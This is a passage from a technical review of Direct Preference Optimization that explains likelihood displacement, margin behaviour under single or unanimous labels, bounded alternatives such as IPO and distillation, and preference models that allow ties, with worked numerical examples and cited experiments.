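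*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this problem likelihood underdetermination and traces it to an incomplete term in the loss. The paper shows that the DPO loss, averaged over all the answers that could have entered the data, has the same gradient as the sum of two terms. The first raises or lowers each answer's log-probability according to how often the answer wins. The second ignores the labels and penalizes changing any two answers' probabilities by different factors. If the second term is complete, covering every possible answer, the probabilities of all uncompared answers change by the same factor at the optimum, while those of winners change by a larger factor and those of losers by a smaller one.

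With a single preference pair, the preferred answer then has the largest factor. The factors average to one when weighted by the reference model's probabilities, so the largest is at least one and the preferred answer can't lose probability. This rules out Model 1. Ordinary DPO computes the second term only on the labeled pairs, so nothing constrains the factors of those answers relative to the factors of the other answers.

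Computing the full term would mean summing over every text the model could write. Sampling extra answers is slow, since generating text takes 10 to 100 times as long as training on it, and any sample would still leave out most answers. Guo and colleagues instead treat all unlabeled answers as one large answer, whose probability is one minus the labeled answers' total probability. In a comparison graph, this adds one node linked to every labeled answer. No judge compared anything with that node, so its links reflect the developers' wish to keep the model near the reference model.

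### What a loss of zero implies

A theorem in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with DPO as their losses approach zero. In both cases the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, but only SFT guarantees that the preferred answer's probability approaches one. The paper's counterexample for DPO has three answers with reference probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the first is preferred to the second. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero, although the preferred answer is less likely than before. The SFT loss is zero only if the model always gives the first answer.

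The theorem describes an ideal that training rarely reaches. If a dataset contains two different target answers to one prompt, their probabilities can't both approach one, so the SFT loss can't approach zero. The theorem also doesn't cover prompts outside the training data. It does identify what each loss can penalize, and the training curves in the same paper follow the predicted pattern. Yin and colleagues trained small code models on 2,500 examples and tracked the log-probabilities of several kinds of answers. SFT steadily raised the log-probability of the preferred answer. DPO lowered the log-probabilities of every kind of answer they tracked, especially the rejected ones, and the preferred answer's log-probability fell even when DPO came after SFT.

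They regard the free probability as sometimes useful. When tests can verify that a program is correct, moving probability away from a correct program gains nothing. When the goal is an efficient program, the preferred answer in the data may not be the best possible, and probability moved away from it may go to a better one. They report that experiments on six coding tasks support this division. SFT was the more stable method for correctness, security and code quality, while SFT followed by DPO worked best for efficiency, complexity and conciseness. But DPO has no information about better answers outside its data, so any such gain depends on what the model already tends to write.

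### Likelihood displacement

Several research groups noticed in 2024 that preferred answers became less probable during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the first full account that October, in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and named the phenomenon likelihood displacement. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while training reduces the loss. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

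In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues had models reply in one word whether they agreed with a statement. After a brief round of SFT, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt with a single preference pair. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants such as a lowercase "yes". When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and much of it went to "Yes". Since there was one prompt and one token per answer, neither long answers nor conflicts between examples can explain the reversal.

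The same thing happened in a more realistic test. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and had each model write two answers to every prompt. They marked refusals as preferred over answers that complied, and when both answers refused or both complied, a reward model picked the preferred one. Training with DPO on these pairs was meant to increase refusals, but it reduced them from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT on the training prompts. Refusals fell by similar amounts on prompts not used in training.

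For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the comparison showed which wording of a refusal the reward model scored higher. Every answer that complied was outside the pair, like the third answer in the table. Training on a model's own answers naturally produces such pairs when the model already behaves fairly well, so the result is not peculiar to one badly designed dataset. It doesn't follow that DPO usually makes models less safe. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently benign.

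### How the gradients move probability

The three-answer table shows that displacement is possible, but not why training would cause it. The explanation starts with how a model assigns probabilities to tokens. The model computes a number called a logit for each token, takes its exponential, and divides by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) derives how a training step changes the logits when only the last layer is updated.

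A supervised step raises the target's logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. DPO applies this step to the preferred answer and its reverse to the rejected answer. The reverse step lowers the rejected token's logit and raises all the others, again in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose four tokens have the probabilities below, and we apply one reverse step of size 1 to the last one.

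| Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.06 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

Token A gains ten percentage points, mostly from B and C, even though the rejected token had only one to lose. Ren calls this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected token is already improbable, and it raises the probability of whatever the model was already most likely to write.

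If the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same text, the proportional parts of the two steps cancel. The preferred token's logit rises, the rejected token's logit falls by the same amount, and the other logits don't change. After the two answers diverge, their tokens follow different text, so the steps no longer cancel completely, and squeezing can accumulate over a long answer. Ren confirmed this in a toy model with 16 tokens. Training on random target sequences alone made the predicted distributions flatter, while adding an equal number of rejected sequences made them more peaked.

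Cancellation should have protected the one-word answers in the experiment with "No" and "Never", since both follow the same prompt. Razin and colleagues attribute that result to how training changes the model's internal representation of the prompt. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h, and every token z has its own list W_z. To compute the token's logit, W_z · h, the model multiplies matching entries and adds the results. To widen the margin, DPO moves h in the direction W_No − W_Never. Because the two words have similar lists, the subtraction removes most of what they share, including much of what distinguishes both of them from "Yes".

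A small example shows how the preferred word can become less likely. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the words have the two-number lists (3, 1) for "No", (3, −1) for "Never" and (−3, 4) for "Yes". Subtracting the list for "Never" from the list for "No" gives (0, 2). Moving h in this direction changes the three logits in proportion to 2, −2 and 8. If the words' probabilities are 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, the probability-weighted average change is 2.4, and a word gains probability only if its own logit changes by more than that. The log-probabilities therefore begin to change at rates of −0.4 for "No", −4.4 for "Never" and +5.6 for "Yes". The margin between "No" and "Never" grows, as DPO requires, but "No" becomes less likely.

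For answers of many tokens, Razin and colleagues turn this analysis into a score that developers can compute before training. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at each position of the preferred answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

A high CHES score means that the model represents the two answers similarly, and the theory predicts that training on such pairs lowers the probability of the preferred answer. To test this, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and trained models on separate subsets of 512 pairs. In every model, subsets with higher scores lowered the probability of the preferred answers more, while those with the lowest scores raised it. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of their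 final embeddings, did not predict displacement. The raw CHES score also tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer, so for filtering they used a version that corrects for length.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also changes the probability of responses other than its target. Ren found that SFT at first raises the probability of paraphrases of the target, which later falls as the model concentrates on the exact wording. It also keeps raising the probability of target answers that belong to other prompts, which Ren suggests may contribute to some factual errors. Despite these side effects, the loss still keeps the probability of the target itself high.

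### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to add the SFT loss on the preferred answer to the DPO loss. In the refusal experiment this prevented the drop, but Razin and colleagues got higher refusal rates by keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but beyond that refusals fell again, so the better remedy on this dataset meant discarding at least 85 percent of the comparisons. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still treats displacement as a critical problem for methods of this kind.

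Asadi and colleagues supply the missing equation instead. In one version, they keep the sum of the two answers' log-probabilities constant, so the preferred answer gains exactly as much as the rejected one loses. For a margin of 4, one rises by 2 and the other falls by 2. In practice they penalize departures from the rule, which adds another setting to tune. The developers choose the rule, and no comparison supports it over another way of dividing the margin.

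A 2026 proposal changes the penalty from which DPO derives its loss. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, consider penalties of the form

D_f = Σ π_ref(y|x) · f(t), where t = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

The KL divergence is the case f(t) = t·log t. This function is zero at t = 1, where an answer's probability has not changed, and lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. Summed over all answers, the divergence is still never negative, because some answers must gain the probability that others lose. But Pipano and colleagues prove that a penalty covering only the answers in the dataset gives exactly the same DPO loss. Making both answers in a pair less likely can reduce this partial penalty. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the optimal model cuts every answer in the dataset to 37 percent of its reference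 probability or less.

They therefore look for a function whose lowest point is at t = 1 or above, and choose f(t) = (log t)²/2, which is zero at t = 1 and positive everywhere else. This function is not convex (its curve does not bend upward throughout), but they prove that DPO can be derived without convexity as long as the slope falls without limit as t approaches zero. In the resulting loss, called SquaredPO, an answer's implicit reward is β·(log t)/t instead of β·log t. This is equivalent to dividing β by t, so the coefficient doubles when an answer's probability halves.

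The new reward also lets the loss level off at a much smaller margin. With β = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, DPO needs a margin of 460 to reach a modeled preference of 99 percent. If the preferred answer keeps its original probability, SquaredPO reaches 99 percent at a margin of 4.6, when the rejected answer has fallen to 1 percent of its original probability.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the trained models' summaries with the original model's. A third method they tested, χPO, adds another term to the KL penalty.

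| Passes through the data | SquaredPO win rate | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO remained stable while DPO deteriorated badly. But SquaredPO's win rate was 51 percent, so its summaries were hardly better than the untrained model's, and part of its stability may come from learning little. After one pass, DPO was slightly ahead in win rate and on two general benchmarks, although the difference in win rate was not statistically significant and the training used standard DPO settings. Preferred answers also lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the preferred answers that lost probability during the first pass, 99.6 percent kept losing it in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.2 percent under SquaredPO.

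Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition on f is necessary for preventing displacement, but not that it is sufficient. In the three-answer example, the SquaredPO loss is lower for Model 1, where the preferred answer has dropped to 10 percent, than for Model 2, because the rejected answer has fallen further. The loss can slow displacement by leveling off early, but it doesn't rule it out.

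### Relative change and final order

A preferred answer can gain probability in DPO and still remain less likely than the rejected one. The final log-odds between the two answers are the reference model's log-odds plus the margin:

log[ π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x) ] = log[ π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] + Δ

Suppose the reference model favors the rejected answer by 5 nats (natural-log units), making it about 148 times as probable. If training produces a margin of 4, the trained model still favors the rejected answer by 1 nat, or 2.7 to 1. The DPO loss is the same as for the pair worked out by hand earlier, where the reference model favored the rejected answer by only 2 nats and a margin of 4 reversed the order.

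The usual measure of training accuracy has the same limitation. It counts a pair as correct whenever Δ is positive. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that this accuracy measures how often the preferred answer has become more likely relative to the other answer than it was under the reference model, even if both have lost probability. A model can therefore reach 100 percent accuracy without changing which answer is more likely in any pair.

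Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, a paper of May 2026, ask what this means for the claim that DPO optimizes the same objective as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method with a separate reward model. The optimal RLHF model has log-odds equal to the reference model's log-odds plus the score gap divided by β. If the reference model favors the rejected answer strongly enough, even this optimal model will favor it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods are equivalent only if, for every pair,

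log[ π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] > −(score gap)/β

When the condition fails, they argue, DPO can settle in an "undesirable solution space", where the preferred answer has gained on the rejected one but is still less probable. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, they found that the condition fails in 45.5 percent of the pairs. The average correction from the reward was 0.20 nats, while the reference model's log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.69. This correction was far too small to change the order in most pairs, so the violation rate is close to the share of pairs in which the reference model already favored the rejected answer.

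The condition correctly describes when the optimal RLHF model puts the preferred answer first, but it is less convincing as the boundary between RLHF and DPO. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that DPO's algebra holds whether or not the condition does. With a score gap of 0.4, judges should choose the preferred answer about 60 percent of the time. If the labels split in that proportion and β = 0.1, the DPO loss is lowest at Δ = 4, the same margin as the optimal RLHF model. With a reference model at −5, both methods end at −1 and put the two answers in the wrong order. The methods differ when all the labels on the pair agree, because DPO's best margin is then infinite, while the RLHF optimum for a finite score gap stays finite. This happens even for pairs that satisfy the condition.

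Ranking two particular texts by probability is also an incomplete measure of a model's behavior. Longer answers are usually less probable, and length may account for much of the large spread that Yang and colleagues found. A model that usually writes helpful answers can still give a detailed, helpful answer a lower probability than one particular short, poor answer.

Their experiments do show that the starting point matters. They first fine-tuned the model on rejected answers from 20, 30 or 40 percent of the data, then applied DPO to the rest. DPO's length-corrected win rates against a fixed baseline were 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0 percent. Their method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), which requires an extra margin from each pair, reached 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3 percent. This may be partly because DPO's updates weaken before it has overcome a large deficit. With β = 0.1, the weight on a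 pair falls by only about a quarter as the margin grows from 0 to 5, but by 98 percent as it grows from 0 to 47, one standard deviation in their data.

DPO and RLHF can also give different results because a network can't adjust every answer independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that when no setting of the language model's parameters can reproduce the true score gaps, DPO's compromise depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. That compromise can reverse preferences or even give a lower average reward than the reference model. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), RLHF can do better when the language model is too limited, and DPO can do better when RLHF's reward model is too limited.

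### Good training margins without refusals

Training can improve the margin without improving the model's behavior. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026), a report from Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, describes three attempts to use DPO to make small Brazilian-Portuguese models refuse harmful requests. In the second, each preference pair set a good refusal against a harmful answer the model had written. With β = 0.1, training ended with almost 100 percent accuracy and an average score gap of 1.03, but the model refused none of 16 harmful requests it had not trained on and none of the four training prompts the team tried.

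Displacement can't explain this failure, because the refusals gained probability. Their average implicit reward was 0.85, which at β = 0.1 means their log-probability rose by an average of 8.5 nats, making a typical refusal nearly 5,000 times as likely. The harmful answers fell by only about 1.8 nats, to about a sixth of their former probability. If a refusal starts at a probability of one in a billion, a 5,000-fold increase raises it only to one in 200,000.

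Menezes and colleagues add that the training measure scores each token of a fixed answer given the answer's preceding tokens. When the model writes freely, its first few tokens determine whether it refuses. A model that begins by complying never reaches the later part of a refusal, however probable training has made that part.

The evidence comes from a small model and few test prompts. A model that refused 17 percent of the time would still produce no refusals in 16 responses about 5 percent of the time. The third attempt used a much larger set, about 28,400 pairs from other sources, on the next version of the model, but it didn't make that model safer either.

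The new version had refused about 1 to 3 percent of harmful requests. After supervised training on refusals, it refused 97.2 percent of 218 harmful requests that were not in its training data. This wasn't a controlled comparison of the two methods, because the examples differed in number and content. Supervised training also needed a careful balance of examples. In an earlier round, when general-purpose examples made up only about a tenth of the mix, the model refused every harmful request in a small test but also half of the harmless ones.

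## Strong, weak and unanimous preferences

How far apart DPO should move two answers depends on how strongly judges prefer one of them. Suppose many judges compare the same two answers and a share p of them prefers the first. Averaged over their labels, the DPO loss for the pair is

−p · log σ(βΔ) − (1−p) · log σ(−βΔ)

where Δ is the log-ratio margin in favor of the first answer. The slope of this curve is β·(σ(βΔ) − p), so the loss is lowest when the modeled preference σ(βΔ) equals p. Solving for the margin gives

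Δ = (1/β) · log( p/(1−p) )

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, write the same optimum as a ratio of probabilities. Training multiplies the reference model's odds between the two answers by (p/(1−p))^(1/β). With β = 0.1 and nine in ten judges agreeing, the factor is 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. The average change per token is small because answers are long. If two 200-token answers share the change equally, the log-probability of an average token moves by about 0.055.

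| Share preferring the first answer | Log-odds | Best margin Δ (β = 0.1) | Information per comparison, p(1−p) | Standard error of the log-odds, 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 22 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 46 | 0.0099 | 1.0 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 0 | none |

### Easy to order, hard to measure

The last two columns show how well comparisons determine the log-odds. The information in one comparison is p(1−p), and after n comparisons the standard error is 1/√(n·p(1−p)). When almost everyone chooses the same answer, another vote for it is expected and adds little information.

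The direction of a strong preference is therefore easy to find, but its size is hard to measure. At p = 0.99, a single comparison gives the right order 99 percent of the time. But after 100 comparisons, an interval of two standard errors on either side runs from log-odds of 2.6 to 6.6, or from a 93 percent preference to a 99.9 percent one. With β = 0.1, the best margin could be from 26 to 66 nats. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because all 100 judges agree 37 percent of the time, which makes the estimate infinite. Measuring this preference as precisely as 100 comparisons measure an even one would take about 2,500 comparisons. The size of a weak preference is easier to measure, but its direction is harder to find. At p = 0.55, 100 comparisons give the log-odds to within about 0.2, but a majority of the judges picks the wrong answer about 13 percent of the time.

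The log-odds scale also magnifies differences between near-certain preferences. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out that a small increase in a probability already close to 1 counts as much in DPO as a much larger increase near one half. Going from 98 to 99 percent adds 0.70 to the log-odds, about as much as going from 50 to 67 percent. The largest margins in DPO are therefore the ones estimated least accurately from the data.

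### One label is always unanimous

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the observed share for the chosen answer is always 100 percent. If 80 percent of judges would prefer the first answer, a single label will favor the second 20 percent of the time. Whichever answer it favors, the loss is lowest when that answer's margin is infinite. Collecting three labels helps only somewhat, since all three would still agree 52 percent of the time.

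Common practice makes the labels look even more decisive. Chen and colleagues mention that Llama 3's developers discarded pairs with similar answers, and that Qwen2's developers sampled several answers and paired the best with the worst.

Azar and colleagues drew a striking conclusion about the KL coefficient. If the observed preference is 1, the log-odds are infinite, and dividing infinity by β leaves it infinite. The best model then never writes the rejected answer, whether β is 0.01 or 100. They tested this with three answers, A, B and C, and one label per pair, with A beating B and C, and B beating C. DPO ended by always choosing A at every value of β they tried. (An undefeated answer also violates Ford's condition for finite scores.)

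Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a version for whole datasets. They assume that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each answer. Every pair's margin then goes to infinity at the optimum, for any positive β. They write that β can slow the drift toward this solution but "cannot alter the final destination." They consider the assumptions more realistic than they look, because each pair usually has only one or a few labels, while the model has billions of parameters.

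The same labels cause less trouble in RLHF. Azar and colleagues observe that its reward models underfit in practice, so their scores stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

### Early stopping and shared parameters

The argument about where training eventually ends up is correct, but training might never get near that point. A pair's influence on the next update shrinks as its margin grows. If plain gradient descent with a constant step size is run on a single pair, reaching a modeled preference of 0.99 takes about ten times as many steps as reaching 0.9, and reaching 0.999 takes about ten times as many again. In the experiment with three answers, Azar and colleagues ran 18,000 steps on batches of nine, so each of the three labels came up about 54,000 times. Language model developers usually go through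 their preference data only a few times.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models this by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops once the slope of its loss falls below a threshold τ. The margin at that point is

Δ = (1/β) · log( β/τ − 1 )

With τ = 0.001, training stops at a margin of 46 for β = 0.1 and 12 for β = 0.5, so the coefficient affects where a finite run ends. A very small β can also keep training from starting. In this model, the predicted preference at the stopping point is 1 − τ/β, or 0.99 for β = 0.1. Stopping there has the same effect as assuming that 99 percent of judges agree on every pair, whether or not they do.

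Measurements by Chen and colleagues suggest that β matters in practice. They trained a translation model with DPO on pairs with a clear winner, then measured score gaps on new clear pairs. The average gap was 8.2 with β = 0.1, 9.5 with β = 0.5 and 10.0 with β = 1. Dividing by β gives margins of 82, 19 and 10 nats, so a larger β kept the model much closer to its starting point. All three gaps still correspond to modeled preferences above 99.9 percent. That may be reasonable for clear pairs, but the model was about as confident on pairs of nearly equal quality. At β = 0.1, the gaps on those pairs averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 13, so the model strongly favored one translation or the other without good reason.

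Early stopping is also imprecise because every pair gets the same stopping time. A margin of 4 is right for a 60 percent preference but far too small for a 99 percent one. With one label each, the two pairs have identical losses, so any difference in how fast their margins grow comes from how the model represents the answers. Likelihood displacement is also worse when the two answers are similar. Fisch and colleagues point out that stopping early enough to protect such pairs therefore leaves the model undertrained on the others.

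Shared parameters offer better protection. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain a polite answer and a curt one, each pair is labeled once, and the polite answer wins 900 times. A model that can tell the answers apart only by their politeness must use the same score gap for every pair, and the best gap is log 9, or about 2.2. Each pair looks unanimous because it has only one label, but together the labels are in effect 1,000 votes on politeness. However, a large network can also tell the pairs apart by other features, and with enough training it can memorize the 100 exceptions.

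Real training lies between these cases. When Chen and colleagues added pairs of nearly equal quality to the training data, each with a winner chosen by a tiny difference in score, the average gap on clear pairs fell from 8.2 to 2.4 at β = 0.1. If every answer had its own parameter, the new pairs could not have affected the old ones. The infinite margins in Fisch and colleagues' theorem therefore describe the direction in which single labels push a model. How far the model moves depends on how long it trains and how much the pairs share.

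### Finite targets

Azar and colleagues proposed replacing the log-odds with something bounded. In their general objective, the model maximizes the average of some increasing function of the probability that its answer beats a randomly drawn alternative, minus the usual KL penalty. If that function is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the optimum is the same as DPO's. If it is the probability itself, the result is identity preference optimization (IPO), with the loss

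( Δ − 1/(2β) )²

for each preference pair. With β = 0.1 the target margin is 5, which in DPO would correspond to a preference of only 62 percent. In a case with two equally likely answers and unanimous judges, the optimal IPO model chooses the preferred answer 99 percent of the time with β = 0.1, 62 percent of the time with β = 1 and 51 percent of the time with β = 10. The optimal DPO model always chooses it.

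Label smoothing, which Kruzhilov lists as cDPO, keeps the logistic loss but assumes that a share ε of the labels are wrong. Each label then counts as 1 − ε of a vote for the winner and ε for the loser. With ε = 0.1, the best margin for a single label equals DPO's margin for a 90 percent preference.

A third modification subtracts an offset from the score gap, which makes the loss −log σ(βΔ − offset). The table compares the best margins for a single pair at β = 0.1.

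| Loss | 60% agree | 90% agree | 99% agree | One label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.1 | 22 | 46 | infinite |
| IPO | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 3.2 | 15 | 21 | 22 |
| Offset of 1.1 | 7.8 | 32 | 57 | infinite |

When a pair has a single label, training with an offset still pushes the margin between the two responses toward infinity. The offset does keep the updates from that pair strong for longer. With an offset of 1.1 and β = 0.1, the margin must be 11 nats larger than in DPO before the updates weaken as much. If developers give strong preferences larger offsets, the responses in those pairs will be further apart whenever training stops.

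Graded labels can have the same limitation. GAPO, one method in Kruzhilov's list, takes an estimate p̂ of the share of judges who agree and multiplies β by 2p̂ − 1. This factor is 0.8 for a 90 percent preference and 0.2 for a 60 percent preference. But the slope of the loss never reaches zero, so the estimate changes how fast the margin grows without stopping its growth. Replacing p with p̂ in the averaged DPO loss would give the margin a finite target.

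IPO and label smoothing remove the infinity by giving every pair with a single label the same finite target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that IPO's uniform target, a score gap of 1/2, is too high for weak preferences and too low for strong ones. A pair on which 55 percent of judges agree has a true gap of 0.2, and one on which 99 percent agree has a gap of 4.6, but IPO gives both the same target if each has a single label. The objection is fair, though DPO does not distinguish the two pairs from single labels either. Developers also have to choose the target. *ξ-DPO* (2026) gives the usual search range for IPO's coefficient as 0.01 to 1, which corresponds to target margins from 50 nats down to 0.5 nats.

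Fisch and colleagues raise a subtler problem: under IPO, further evidence that one answer is better than another can shrink the margin between them. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, with one label each and a target of 5 nats. IPO then puts A 10 nats above C. If a judge also compares A with C and prefers A, the best compromise between the three targets puts A only 6.7 nats above C. By IPO's own objective, however, the smaller margin is right, and the margin of 10 came from leaving out a comparison. A beats a randomly drawn answer 83 percent of the time and C does so 17 percent of the time, counting a draw against itself as half a win, and dividing the difference by β gives 6.7. IPO's margins measure differences in average win rate, which do not add up along a chain of comparisons as differences in latent scores do.

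A finite margin is still only a change relative to the reference model. IPO can therefore leave the rejected answer more probable than the preferred one, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) explains. It also does not keep either probability close to its starting value, according to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023).

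Fisch and colleagues' own method, distillation, takes its targets from a reward model. They first train the reward model on the preference pairs and then train the language model with the loss

( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − βΔ )²

so the target margin is the reward gap divided by β. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.5 gives a target of 5 and a gap of 3 gives a target of 30. The reward model learns from the same single labels, but it can pool them across similar answers and its scores are always finite. The margins are then only as good as its estimates of strength.

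### Ties

Some judges have no preference, and forcing them to choose turns a coin flip into a label that looks unanimous. Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties half a century ago. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper assumed in 1967 that a judge cannot perceive small differences, so a win must clear a threshold α. With a score gap of s in favor of A,

P(A wins) = σ(s − α), P(B wins) = σ(−s − α)

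and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Roger Davidson's model of 1970 instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

P(tie) = 2ν · √( P(A wins) · P(B wins) )

where ν controls how common ties are. Chen and colleagues put both models into DPO and set α = log 3 and ν = 1, so that two equal answers tie half the time. At a score gap of 2, Bradley–Terry gives A an 88 percent chance of winning. Rao–Kupper gives 71 percent to a win, 25 percent to a tie and 4 percent to a loss, and Davidson gives 53, 39 and 7 percent.

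In either model, the best margin is zero for a tied pair but still infinite for a pair with a single clear winner. If the data contain no ties, the Rao–Kupper loss is DPO with a fixed offset of α.

With ν = 1, Davidson's formulas simplify in a revealing way:

P(A wins) = σ(s/2)², P(tie) = 2 · σ(s/2) · σ(−s/2)

These are the probabilities for two independent Bradley–Terry comparisons with half the score gap, where a tie means one win each. Chen and colleagues' Davidson method is therefore equivalent to ordinary DPO with β halved and two labels per pair. Both labels favor the winner if the pair is clear, and there is one in each direction if it is tied.

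To test the methods, Chen and colleagues had the language model BLOOMZ write 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, giving about 16,000 pairs of each kind. Ordinary DPO requires a winner in every pair, so for tied pairs they chose the translation with the slightly higher score. The table shows average score gaps on new pairs for β = 0.1, with standard deviations across pairs.

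| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The Davidson model's average gap on clear pairs is almost twice that of DPO trained on the same pairs. Most of this difference is a change of units, since halving β doubles the gap that corresponds to a given preference. The improvement on tied pairs is real, because the spread shrinks from 4.8 to 2.0 even though the change of units alone would have doubled it. The models with ties also recognized ties better. When the Rao–Kupper rule was used to sort new pairs into clear and tied, DPO trained on clear pairs identified 33 percent of the ties. The Rao–Kupper model identified 72 percent, though it also missed more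 clear preferences.

The effect on the translations themselves was more modest. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translations worse at almost every distance from the reference model. With explicit ties, quality was about the same as for DPO on clear pairs alone, but the models drifted less from the reference model, as measured by KL divergence. An experiment with summaries of Reddit posts had a similar result. Judges did not declare the ties in either experiment. For the summaries, Chen and colleagues used an earlier DPO model to find the pair with the smallest score gap for each prompt.

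Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, found forced choices in UltraFeedback. In one pair, two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois contain nearly the same facts and both have a score of 8.5 from GPT-4, but the dataset marks one as preferred. The researchers used the Rao–Kupper model to train Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on 20,000 pairs, of which up to 30 percent were ties. This method predicted preferences on new data more accurately than DPO, even when the training data contained no ties. Without ties, its loss differs from DPO's only by an offset, so that part of the gain can't come from information in the ties.

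Discarding ties can bias the remaining preferences, as *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues. Whether it does depends on how ties arise. Suppose the true score gap is 2 and ties follow the Rao–Kupper model with α = log 3. The odds among the judges who choose are about 16 to 1, which corresponds to a gap of 2.8, so an analyst who drops the ties overestimates the true gap. If ties follow Davidson's model, the odds among the remaining judges match the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and dropping the ties loses data but adds no bias.

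### How the repaired losses perform

Fisch and colleagues compared DPO, IPO and distillation on summaries whose labels had a misleading association with length. A reward model, which generally favored longer summaries, was used both to label the training pairs and to evaluate the final results. They selected training sets of 30,000 labeled pairs, and the share of pairs in which the longer summary won ranged from 20 to 80 percent across the sets. When the longer summary won half the time or less, all the distilled models significantly outperformed both DPO and IPO. Distilling from several reward models with different length biases worked especially well.

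They also tested a version of DPO with a separate KL penalty, which gives it a finite target without a reward model. It brought no benefit over distillation, which suggests that a finite target matters less than a good estimate of each preference's strength. The test may have favored distillation, though, because the judge was also a reward model built from the same base model. On a dataset of helpful dialogues without the artificial bias, distillation's advantage nearly disappeared. Models distilled from one reward model beat the supervised starting model 65.6 percent of the time, compared with 64.2 percent for DPO.

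More recent comparisons differ on how much the form of the loss matters. *ξ-DPO* reports that Mistral performed poorly when trained with a method that has no margin constraint. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) ran a broader and more controlled test in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They gave eight methods, including DPO, IPO and SimPO (which uses a fixed offset), the same supervised starting point and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. After tuning, every method performed about as well as DPO or worse. Performance depended most on whether a loss compares the two answers with each other or pushes each one toward its own target, and the differences appeared mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

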